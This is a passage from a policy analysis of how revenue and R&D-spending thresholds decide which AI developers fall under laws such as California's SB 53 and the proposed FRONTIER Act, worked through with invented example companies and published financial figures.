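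An attacker who downloads a model also cares about the cost of running it. AISI compared two pairs of models on tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, which may differ from the real cost of the computing, and they leave out tasks that either model couldn't do reliably. They still suggest that anyone who can obtain a capability can usually afford to use it.

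Premise 1 therefore holds for the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but is much weaker for those that follow. Estimates of training compute suggest that some followers spend far less on each model. Their lag of four to seven months does not by itself prove that they are poor, since a well-funded company can be half a year behind. A financial screen set high enough to cover only the leaders would probably miss a few developers that publish, within a year, models as capable as those that prompted the law.

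A law that covers only the leaders would still be useful in that case. If a covered developer has to report that its new model can attack corporate networks, defenders have perhaps half a year to prepare before a similar model becomes free to download. The law would not stop that later release.

### What accounts contain and who can check them

Whether Premise 2 holds depends on which figure a law uses. Merrowby's accounts clearly show its research spending but report zero revenue. Research spending can also be misleading, because a developer records only its own costs. A developer that modifies a published open-weight model records the cost of its changes, though another company paid for most of the capability. Maldonado lists several cheap ways to derive a small model from a large one, such as removing some of its parameters or storing them less precisely. A thief who copied a laboratory's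 parameters would record almost no research spending.

A financial threshold has the advantage of relying on accounts that companies already keep for tax and for their investors. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, developers could stay outside it by not testing for them. That would be a serious drawback, because the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about such abilities. A financial threshold doesn't give developers this reason to avoid safety research. It can also be applied before anyone agrees on how to measure, for example, a model's tendency to deceive.

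Supporters of compute thresholds claim similar advantages for their measure. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which favours training compute, concedes that there is no agreed standard for counting it and recommends using it as a filter for deciding what to examine more closely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that verifying training compute may require monitoring the computers a developer uses.

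Revenue is easier to verify than training compute or AI research spending, because accountants have standard rules for it and auditors check it every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would be harder to audit, because an auditor would have to decide which projects aim at general-purpose AI and could confirm last year's spending much more easily than this year's plans. These problems matter mainly for developers close to the threshold. A company that spent $3 billion would have to hide or relabel more than two-thirds of it to get below $1 billion, which auditors would probably notice. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations is easier to avoid, since a developer that expects its next model to slightly exceed it can train the model for a shorter time.

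Premise 3 is therefore true of revenue, and of research spending if the amounts are large. Revenue is the easiest figure to check but often the least informative about danger.

### Sparing small firms

The technology policy writer Neil Chilson attacked California's exemption for small developers in *More on SB 53*, published shortly before the bill passed. He argued that if legislators fear what large models can do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant, since a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". He also objected that the revenue threshold counts sales from every line of business. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers.

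The figure of 9,100 overstates the problem because, as Chilson acknowledges, almost all of these businesses will license a frontier model instead of training one, which leaves them outside the law. His objection to the exemption is stronger, but it does not necessarily mean that startups need more duties. Chilson thinks the risks are small and that the law costs more than it is worth for companies of any size, so he could just as consistently support removing the duties from everyone.

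He himself offers two practical defences of the exemption. The first is that it helped the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, assemble enough support. That is a good reason to accept an imperfect bill, especially after the veto of SB 1047, but it doesn't show which developers are dangerous. The second is that writing a framework and running the programme behind it takes a small company about as much work as a large one, so without the exemption the law could protect established developers from new competitors.

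Chilson gives no estimate of that cost. Suppose the heavier duties cost $3 million a year, or 15% of revenue for a startup that takes in $20 million. To come under the law at all, that startup must train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which costs between $56 million and $100 million in computing at the rental prices used earlier. The duties would add about 3% to 5% to that bill. A company that can pay for the training can usually pay for the framework too. The compute threshold already exempts most small firms, so a revenue test mainly exempts developers that have raised a lot of money but sold little.

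A fixed cost could still discourage some new developers, particularly if states follow Illinois and add independent audits. Economists also dislike thresholds because a company may avoid growing past them. Chilson mentions France, where some duties begin at fifty employees. These are reasons to make duties cheaper for small developers, perhaps with simpler forms or publicly funded evaluations. Exempting small developers altogether is harder to justify if their models are as capable as any other developer's.

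California's legislators expected they might have to revisit the exemption. Chilson quotes a finding in the bill that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The finding is sensible, but legislating is slow. The law directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). After the veto of SB 1047, the state took a year to enact SB 53, which came into force three months later. Open-weight models now take four to seven months to match a new cyber capability. If legislators wait until a small developer has a dangerous model, copies will probably have spread worldwide before they can vote.

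### Finding the dangerous developer or the one that can pay

Much of the disagreement about financial screens comes from using one number both to identify developers whose models could cause a catastrophe and to identify those that can afford expensive duties. Tran writes that California's $500 million threshold ensures that the heaviest duties fall on the developers with the most powerful and potentially riskiest systems. The state itself refers only to well-resourced developers. The state's description is more accurate, because a revenue threshold misses a developer like Merrowby however powerful its model is.

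Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that regulators relied on the assumption that capability came from ever larger training runs. Only rich companies could afford those, so for several years the developers most in need of attention were also the ones best able to bear the burden of regulation. If other methods become more important, he expects many more companies to produce frontier models. A rule designed for a few rich developers could then miss some that need attention, even if it still identified those able to bear the burden.

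California's working group made the same distinction in June 2025, before legislators added a revenue test to SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* groups possible thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of a model, the model's abilities or its effect on society. It recommends choosing thresholds that fit the purpose of the rule. A law meant to protect startups may reasonably use revenue or the number of employees. One meant to prevent misuse should use tests of what models can do, and one concerned with widespread disruption should use the number of people who depend on them.

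For AI policy in general, the working group called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". It noted that they could miss a company like DeepSeek, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by ordinary measures such as number of employees. Such thresholds could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The group was almost as critical of relying on training compute alone, and suggested using it as an initial filter that is easy to apply. In its comments to the group, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed that compute thresholds combined with other measures are preferable for now.

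The group's criticism applies much less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. The group mainly objected to measures that ignore what is distinctive about the AI industry, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would count only research spending on general-purpose AI. Their measure excludes the experimenting supermarket chain and includes a laboratory with few employees and an enormous computing budget. However, the group also worried that the monetary cost of a model is hard to compare across developers, and a spending threshold could still miss a capable open-weight developer that spends little.

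SB 53 is harder to reconcile with the group's advice. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill is intended to implement the report's recommendations, but its revenue test counts all of a company's sales, much like the customary measures the group warned against. The test contradicts the report if it is meant to identify the most dangerous developers. It fits the report only if its purpose is to spare developers that cannot afford the heavier duties.

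A law could avoid this confusion by using training compute or AI research spending to decide which developers a regulator examines, and revenue only to set how much each developer pays towards the cost. Some dangerous developers would still fall below every threshold. The EU's AI Act addresses this with a panel of scientists who can alert regulators to a model that may pose systemic risk even if it is below the thresholds.

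## Revenue

Revenue is easy to check, but a legislator who sets a threshold on it still faces four choices. The threshold can count everything customers pay, or only what the developer keeps after a reseller takes its fee. It can use the revenue booked over a year or a run rate. It can count sales worldwide or only those in one country or state, and it can count the whole company's revenue or only revenue from its AI products.

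### How the choices change the result

Ellismoor, an invented company, sells bookkeeping software and access to a general-purpose model that it trained itself. Last calendar year, customers paid $60 million for the software and $480 million for the model. Cloud companies handled $300 million of the model's sales and kept a quarter of that ($75 million). American customers accounted for 60% of Ellismoor's sales. Sales grew during the year and were $70 million in December.

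| What the rule counts | Calculation ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Above $500 million? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Whole company, worldwide, full price | 60 + 480 | 540 | Yes |
| Whole company, worldwide, after cloud companies' fees | 540 − 75 | 465 | No |
| Whole company, American customers only, full price | 540 × 60% | 324 | No |
| AI products only, worldwide, full price | 480 | 480 | No |
| Whole company, worldwide, run rate | 70 × 12 | 840 | Yes |

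Local revenue is the hardest of these to defend in a safety law. If Ellismoor gained customers in Europe and lost some in the United States, its American revenue would fall, but its model would be just as dangerous to Americans and everyone else. A legislature may reasonably hesitate to regulate a company that does no business in its territory. It can address that concern by applying the law only to companies that do some local business, and still use worldwide revenue to judge their size.

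The choice between booked revenue and run rate has already mattered for Anthropic. The company booked $386 million in 2024, well below California's $500 million threshold. But its run rate rose from about $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion, twice the threshold, at the end of the year, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a page by the investment firm inter.capital.

A run rate gives an earlier signal, but it is a poor basis for a legal duty. Multiplying December's revenue by twelve would count one large payment that month twelve times, and Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes private companies' methods as so opaque that rivals can easily attack the results. A statute could prescribe a method, but it would have to settle which months to use and how to treat one-off payments. Booked revenue over the past twelve months avoids most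 of these problems and still reflects changes sooner than a calendar-year total.

### Capability before revenue

A developer's revenue lags behind its models because it has to finish a model, release it and find customers before the model earns money. A law that uses revenue as a test then can't count that money until the accounting period ends. The delay can be long, as it was in OpenAI's early history.

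OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It launched ChatGPT, the product that made it a large business, at the end of that November, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. It has not published accounts for those years, so outsiders cannot date its growth exactly. But ChatGPT existed for only one month of 2022, and OpenAI began charging for it in 2023. That makes 2023 very probably the first year in which its sales could have passed $100 million or $500 million. Under a preceding-calendar-year test, either threshold would then have covered OpenAI from January 2024 at the earliest, about 16 months after it finished training GPT-4 and more than nine months after it released the model. (This leaves the compute threshold aside.)

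Anthropic's history is easier to date because the company published its accounts when it filed to go public. The table takes its revenue figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) and applies only the revenue part of a law like California's.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Large developer the next year at $100 million? | Large developer the next year at $500 million? |
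|---|---:|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | No | No |
| 2024 | 386 | Yes, from January 2025 | No |
| 2025 | 4,585 | Yes | Yes, from January 2026 |

Only the lower threshold would have covered Anthropic in 2025. That year it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude Opus 4 in May and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. It gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help people with modest training make biological weapons. Anthropic did this under a framework it had written itself, which another company with the same revenue and a similar model would not have had to write under the $500 million threshold.

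California's law took effect only in January 2026, so its revenue test never delayed coverage of Anthropic, but it could delay coverage of the next developer that grows as quickly.

Much of the delay in Anthropic's case came from measuring revenue by calendar year. Rijo reports that the company had revenue of $1,163 million in the first half of 2025, including $787 million in the second quarter. First-quarter revenue was therefore $376 million, and the total for the year must have passed $500 million during the second quarter, probably in April. A calendar-year test would not have counted this until the following January.

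A rolling twelve-month test would have covered Anthropic sooner. Anthropic's revenue grew throughout 2024, so the first quarter contributed at most 25% of that year's total, about $97 million. Replacing that quarter with the first quarter of 2025 gives at least $665 million for the twelve months to the end of March 2025. A regulator who checked the total every quarter would have covered Anthropic from 1 April, seven weeks before it released Opus 4. Companies of this size already close their books at least quarterly, so the test would add little work.

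A rolling test does not help before a developer has substantial sales. Anthropic had an operating loss of $551 million in 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its revenue was $41 million, so it must have spent almost $600 million on operations. A revenue threshold low enough to cover Anthropic would also have covered many ordinary startups, unless the law had a compute threshold to exclude them.

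Once a developer has customers, its new models can earn money quickly. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* quotes a disclosure that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 came from model versions released between April and September that year. Such a developer is already far above the threshold when it trains its next model. The delay is therefore mainly a problem with newcomers, whose first powerful models may arrive years before large sales, and with developers like Merrowby that sell little or nothing.

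Outsiders also have to wait for revenue figures. The public had no audited accounts for Anthropic until its filing appeared on 26 October 2026, a gap that Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* had noted beforehand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, describes the filing as the first full view of the company's finances. Researchers who wanted to confirm that Anthropic's 2024 revenue was below $500 million therefore had to wait almost 22 months after the year ended. OpenAI has filed confidentially and does not plan to list its shares this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A regulator could demand a private company's accounts, but an independent researcher has to rely on leaks and estimates.

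### Sales through cloud companies

Anthropic sells much of its AI through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers buy access to Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*).

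Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. Under gross booking, the developer records revenue of $100 and a cost of $20. Under net booking, it records revenue of $80 and no cost. The developer keeps $80 either way, so its profit is the same, but the revenue counted toward a threshold is a fifth lower under net booking.

Accountants choose between the methods by asking whether the developer is the principal in the sale or an agent. A bookshop that sells its own stock is a principal and books the full price, while a travel agent who arranges a flight books only the commission, because the airline provides the flight. When a cloud company resells a developer's model, the answer depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product, according to Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic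 and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

Either the AI developer or the cloud company could reasonably be considered the principal. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. That makes sense, because the customer is paying for Claude, which Anthropic built. But the cloud company sends the bill and may have known the customer for years. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft and considers that figure more accurate. McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees public companies.

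The difference became a public dispute in April 2026. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, called Anthropic's run rate "inflated" in an internal memo, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). She argued that Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google made its revenue look bigger than it was. She also claimed that OpenAI's figures were closer to what a public company would have to report, though Morningstar thought they did not quite meet that standard either.

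By September Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion and OpenAI's about $40 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower its figure by 6% to 10%, which would leave it $19 billion to $21 billion ahead. Judging by the accounts published in October, the effect could be larger. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's fees to its channel partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That increase alone equals about 17% of its revenue in the later period. Net booking might not remove the whole amount, because the channel partners perhaps include others besides the cloud companies. Either way, most of Anthropic's lead would remain.

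The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), and the company priced its shares the same day. This does not settle the argument in Anthropic's favour, because neither the SEC nor any other regulator has passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy, as stated on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Counting revenue gross or net makes no difference to whether Anthropic meets a $500 million threshold. Deducting 17% from its gross revenue would leave about $320 million for 2024 and $3.8 billion for 2025, so it would still be below the threshold in 2024 and above it in 2025. The choice of method matters only for developers whose gross revenue is somewhat above the threshold. If a developer sold everything through cloud companies that kept a third, it could have gross revenue of up to $750 million and still report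 no more than $500 million net.

Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in 2025. A company growing that fast would go from $500 million to $750 million in about two months, but a calendar-year test can delay the heavier duties by a year instead of two months. For example, a developer that ended December with $700 million gross but booked $467 million net would avoid those duties for the whole of the following year.

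A statute that counts "gross" revenue may still miss the fee a cloud company keeps when it sells a developer's models. A company can't subtract its costs from gross revenue, but if the developer is only an agent in the sale, the fee was never part of its revenue. Legislators could avoid the problem by counting everything customers paid for the developer's models, whichever company billed them. The same sale might then count toward the totals of both the developer and the cloud company. That would be unfair in a tax, but it does no harm in a rule that only sorts companies by size.

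### AI revenue inside other products

Anthropic earns its money from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and it sells no advertising, as Rijo notes. Almost all its revenue therefore comes from AI. When a company adds AI to an older product, the share of revenue that comes from AI depends on how its accountants divide the price between the AI and the rest of the product.

Take an invented office-software company, Brindle, with 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. It trains a general-purpose model, adds an assistant that uses the model to every subscription, and raises the price to $23. Brindle now earns $2.76 billion a year. There are at least four ways to work out how much of that comes from AI:

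- Counting only the price rise gives $3 a month from each subscriber, or $360 million a year.
- Brindle also sells the assistant separately for $10 and the old software for $20. Dividing the new price in the same proportions assigns a third of it to AI, or $920 million.
- If 15% of subscribers use the assistant in a typical month, counting only their subscriptions gives $414 million.
- Counting every subscription that includes the assistant gives the full $2.76 billion.

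Two of these totals are below $500 million and two are above it. The total based on the price rise is probably too low, because Brindle may have added the assistant partly to keep customers who would otherwise have left for a rival. The $920 million total best fits ordinary accounting practice, since accountants often divide the price of a bundle in proportion to the parts' separate prices. But Brindle sets those separate prices itself. If it offered the assistant alone for $4, AI would account for a sixth of the subscription price, and the total would drop to $460 million. This change would cost Brindle almost nothing, because few people would buy the assistant separately at either price.

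AI revenue is even harder to measure in search and advertising, because users do not pay. Suppose a search company shows answers written by its own model above the usual results. It could hide the answers from a random 1% of users and compare what advertisers pay per user in each group. If the company earned $50 a year from each user without the answers and $50.60 with them, 500 million users would bring in an extra $300 million a year, which the company could report as AI revenue.

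The experiment might also show that AI-derived revenue is negative, because people who find what they need in the answer may never click on an advertisement. Yet half a billion people would still be reading the model's output, and a fault could mislead all of them. An advertising company also has to decide which software counts as AI. Programs that predict which advertisement a person will click on have used machine learning for many years, but they have little to do with the dangers of general-purpose models.

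Using company-wide revenue makes all this unnecessary, because a company can read the figure straight from its accounts. However, that figure includes unrelated sales, and a merger can raise it overnight. A law that uses AI-derived revenue needs a simple rule for bundles. The most practical might be to count the full price of any subscription that includes a covered model, unless the company can show that a lower figure is fairer. Brindle would then have to justify its $360 million. Anthropic's proposed rules reduce the problem by adding research spending as an alternative test, which a large search company would probably meet however it divided its advertising income.

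### Free and low-priced models

When a developer gives its model away, it has no revenue from the model to attribute, however good the method of attribution. If the developer publishes the parameters and the licence allows it, a cloud company can run the model and charge for it without owing the developer anything. The cloud company then has revenue from a model it did not train. The model therefore does not bring either company under a law that requires the same company to both train the model and earn revenue, as California's does for its heavier duties.

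Closed models can also have many users who pay nothing. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million in computing in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.38 billion for paying customers. By that estimate, free users accounted for as much as a fifth of the computing that served people outside the company. This did not affect whether Anthropic met any threshold, because it had enough paying customers. But a developer that offered only free access while it looked for users could spend as much on free users, reach a very large public and report no revenue.

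Low prices also make revenue understate how much a developer's models are used. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, the same 40 million tasks a year would bring Anthropic $500 million and DeepSeek about $11 million.

Prices also fall at the leading developers. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. If customers pay 40% less per task, Anthropic needs two-thirds more tasks to earn the same revenue. Demand has grown much faster than that so far, so Anthropic's revenue has kept rising. A smaller developer's revenue could stay flat in a price war even as its models become stronger and more popular. A count of users or tasks would capture this growth in use, but it would miss copies that people run on their own machines.

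### Large companies outside AI

A revenue test can also cover far too many companies. Roughly 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that at most ten of them are frontier developers. A test based on company-wide revenue alone would wrongly include at least 9,090 companies. Covering them would waste about $45 billion a year at the combined cost of $5 million per company assumed earlier.

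A compute threshold excludes nearly all of these companies, since few have any reason to train a model large enough to reach it. At the rental prices used earlier, the computing for a run of 10^26 operations would cost a company with just over $500 million in annual sales 11% to 20% of that revenue, not counting researchers' pay. The supermarket chain could afford the same run, which would cost at most 0.2% of its sales, but it would usually get a better model by paying a specialist.

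The companies still wrongly included would be a few rich ones that train a large model as an experiment. California's law gives such a company a reason to license a model instead. In *More on SB 53*, Chilson points out that a company with revenue above $500 million can avoid becoming a large frontier developer by customising someone else's model. He regards this as a distortion of the market, but it is probably a small one, because the duties would add only a few per cent to the cost of training. That might sway an undecided company, but is unlikely to sway one with strong reasons to build its own model.

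Whether licensing is better for safety depends on who trained the model. If the supermarket chain licenses a model from a large developer that has a framework, the regulator has one fewer developer to watch. But the chain's customers then depend on the same system as millions of other people, which makes a fault more damaging. If the chain instead downloads an open-weight model from a publisher with little revenue, neither company is subject to the heavier duties.

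A rich company could also pay a small developer to train a model for it. *More on SB 53* notes that economists object to thresholds partly because thresholds favour large buyers who hand regulated work to smaller, exempt firms. Suppose the chain pays an independent startup $100 million to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The fee counts as revenue for the startup, but the startup would need more than five such contracts in a year to pass $500 million. Neither company would have to publish a framework, because the startup's revenue is too low and the chain did not train the model.

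Customising a model may also carry some legal risk. Chilson reads the bill as placing no duties on a company that fine-tunes another developer's model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A commenter on his article was less certain. The bill's compute count includes the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and the commenter asked why a company that fine-tunes a model would not have to include the compute someone else used to train it.

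Suppose a bank with revenue of $2 billion uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26 to train. On Chilson's reading, the bank has used a thousandth of the threshold and has no duties. If the original run also counts, the bank is a large frontier developer. Chilson's reading fits the purpose of the law much better, since the other would cover any rich company that fine-tuned a large enough model for its own call centre. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that excludes computing done by an unaffiliated developer.

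## R&D spending

Developers pay for research before they have anything to sell, so research and development (R&D) spending can identify a new developer earlier than revenue can. R&D is harder to define, though. While an invoice shows what a customer bought, a computing bill doesn't show whether the company was testing a new idea or answering customers' questions, so someone at the company has to decide whether to count it as R&D.

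### Statistical and accounting definitions

National statistics offices measure R&D using the OECD's Frascati Manual, last revised in 2015. It defines R&D as creative and systematic work that adds to knowledge or devises new applications for existing knowledge. The work must also be new, have an uncertain outcome and produce results that others could reproduce. An experiment with a new training method easily qualifies. A large training run usually does too, because nobody knows beforehand how well the model will perform. Adapting a finished model to a client's documents by a familiar method is routine engineering and normally doesn't count.

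Companies report R&D under different accounting standards. The American standard, ASC 730, defines research as a planned search for new knowledge, and development as using that knowledge to design a new or much better product. Companies must record nearly all of these costs as expenses in the year they arise. Under the international standard, IAS 38, companies also expense research costs, but they must capitalise some development costs, which means recording them as an asset and spreading them over the years in which the product is useful. This applies to costs that arise after a company can show that it is able to finish the product, has the money to do so and will probably profit from it.

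Suppose that in year 1 a fictional developer, Hasketh, spends $300 million on research staff, $600 million on experiments and $200 million on the final training run of a model. It rents all its computers. It releases the model on the first day of year 2 and expects to sell it for two years. The table shows the cost Hasketh would record for this project each year, in millions of dollars.

| Accounting treatment | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
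|---|---:|---:|---:|
| American rules | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |
| International rules, final run capitalised | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| International rules, final run too uncertain to capitalise | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of $1 billion in reported R&D would cover Hasketh in the first and third cases but not in the second, although the staff, the machines and the model are the same. The difference between the second and third cases depends on whether Hasketh's managers were confident in the autumn that the run would work. (American accounting also has separate rules for software, which require companies to capitalise some costs. The example assumes that the model falls outside them.)

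Buying chips would also make the totals differ, because the Frascati Manual counts the full price of research equipment in the year of purchase and excludes the later depreciation that appears in company accounts. A law that refers only to "R&D spending" therefore does not specify which of several totals a developer should report.

### Where the money goes

The final training run, which produces the model a developer releases, takes up a small part of the research budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs at less than a tenth of the $5 billion. Most of the rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

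These estimates depend on documents that OpenAI gave to investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are forecasts. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the amount to $2 billion, which makes the R&D total $5 billion. If OpenAI had used three years, research computing would have cost $3 billion and the total would have been $6 billion.

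Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of those ranges, such as 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give about $350 million.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared the two companies with OpenAI.

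| Developer and period | R&D computing ($ million) | Share spent on final runs | Final runs ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% | 480 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% | 27 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% | 32 |

The share for MiniMax is especially uncertain, because it falls to about 12% if the company's video models are excluded. The total for Z.ai includes only what it paid other companies for computing, not the cost of its own machines. Even so, final runs made up less than half of the spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size and business.

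The share of computing that a developer devotes to R&D rather than to serving customers can change a lot from year to year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion of its $8.95 billion in computing costs on training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. That is about two-thirds, compared with roughly half in the same period a year earlier. OpenAI's R&D share fell from almost three-quarters of its computing budget in 2024 to about half of its computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

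Staff are the other large cost, and developers publish less about them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* cites a Financial Times report that R&D accounted for $19 billion of OpenAI's $34 billion in spending in 2025. Epoch AI says OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. If half of that went to R&D, about $11 billion of the $19 billion paid for other things, mainly salaries, shares for staff and data. This is a rough calculation from sources that may define R&D differently, but it suggests that a threshold based only on computing would leave out a large part of research costs.

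If a law is concerned with AI-driven research, in which models help design and run the experiments that produce their successors, the best reason to prefer R&D spending to the cost of a single model is that a large share of R&D spending goes to experiments. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on experiments that AI agents run and $60 million on the final training run of its next model. A threshold of $100 million in training costs per model would miss this developer, while a threshold of $1 billion in R&D spending would cover it. R&D spending also includes the experiments as they happen, when an agent with a hidden fault could already be doing damage.

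Developers already plan to use AI for AI research. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that a leading company would come to devote 35% of its computing to experiments and another 20% to generating training data, compared with about 20% to training runs. However, an R&D total doesn't show whether people or models are running the experiments, so a regulator would have to ask each developer how much of its research computing AI agents control.

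### How the FRONTIER Act defines development spending

The FRONTIER Act does not use the term R&D. Its spending tests depend on "AI-related development expenditures", which the US House of Representatives defines in a single sentence. Each part of that sentence affects the total:

- **"amounts paid or incurred"**. A company pays when money leaves its account and incurs a cost when it receives what it has to pay for. The tests for large and very large developers then use only the word "incurred", so computing that a developer has paid for but not yet received may not count. A signed contract probably doesn't count either. Anthropic has long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, according to Mint, but it incurs most of that cost only as suppliers deliver the computing.
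- **"in interstate or foreign commerce"**. American laws often use this phrase to show that Congress has the power to act. It is unlikely to exclude much of what a large developer spends.
- **"without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized"**. This removes the difference between the rows of Hasketh's table. The total is $1.1 billion under every set of accounting rules.
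- **"attributable to"**. A developer must divide the cost of anything it uses for several purposes, such as chips that train models at night and serve customers by day. The bill doesn't say how.
- **"artificial intelligence"**. The bill takes its meaning from a 2020 law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That includes software that steers a car or ranks advertisements.
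- **"development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation"**. Serving customers is not on the list, so a popular chatbot doesn't bring its developer closer to the threshold simply by being expensive to run. Research isn't on the list either, but a court would probably treat most of it as development.

Including security and evaluation makes the definition broader than the Frascati Manual's, since guarding a model's parameters is often routine work. The broader definition is the better choice because leaving out safety work would give developers a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research. Its drawback is that a developer that has spent $990 million over three years could become a large developer by spending another $10 million on safety tests, but few companies will be that close to the threshold.

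### Hard cases

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which uses no cash. Accountants record the shares' value as a staff cost, so it probably counts as an amount incurred, although the bill doesn't mention shares. Many private companies grant shares that employees receive only if the company lists on a stock market or is bought, and American accounting rules generally delay the cost until that happens. A developer that grants its researchers $300 million of such shares a year for four years could report none of that cost until it lists, then record up to $1.2 billion in a single day, pushing its reported spending past $1 billion. Legislators could avoid this by counting shares at their value on the day of the grant and spreading that value over the period the employee must work to earn them.

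Even then, the total would depend partly on what investors think of the company. If two developers each grant a researcher 1,000 shares, the one with the higher share price records more R&D spending for the same work.

Companies that invest in AI developers often sell them computing too. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Both companies also compete with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Similarly, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its investors, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

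When an investor buys shares with cash and the developer spends the cash on computing for research, that clearly counts as R&D spending. If the investor instead pays with credits for its own cloud service, the developer does the same research without paying anybody. It has still incurred a cost, because it gave up shares to get the computing. It would be odd for a safety law to treat the two deals differently.

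The value of the credits is less clear. At a list price of $3.60 per chip-hour, $1 billion in credits buys about 278 million chip-hours, which would cost $556 million for a customer that had negotiated a price of $2. Valuing the credits at the price large customers actually pay would give a fairer total. If a cloud company or a government gives a developer computing and gets nothing in return, the developer has neither paid nor incurred anything, so the bill's definition seems to exclude the gift.

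The bill makes no distinction between capitalised and expensed costs, so the full price of a chip used for development appears to count when the company buys it. Suppose Hasketh buys $1.2 billion of chips in January of year 1, uses them only for research, and spends another $50 million a year on development. It passes the $1 billion threshold immediately. But the spending test covers only the previous 36 months, so the purchase drops out of the total early in year 4. Hasketh would then have spent $150 million in the past three years and would no longer be a large developer, even though it could still be using the same chips to train stronger models.

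If the test counted depreciation instead, Hasketh would never reach $1 billion. Over a five-year life the chips would cost $240 million a year, or $720 million in any three years. A better rule would count the market rent of similar chips for as long as the developer uses them, so that owners and renters doing the same work report similar totals. At a rent of $400 million a year, Hasketh would pass the threshold before the end of year 3 and stay above it until it retired the chips or their market rent fell.

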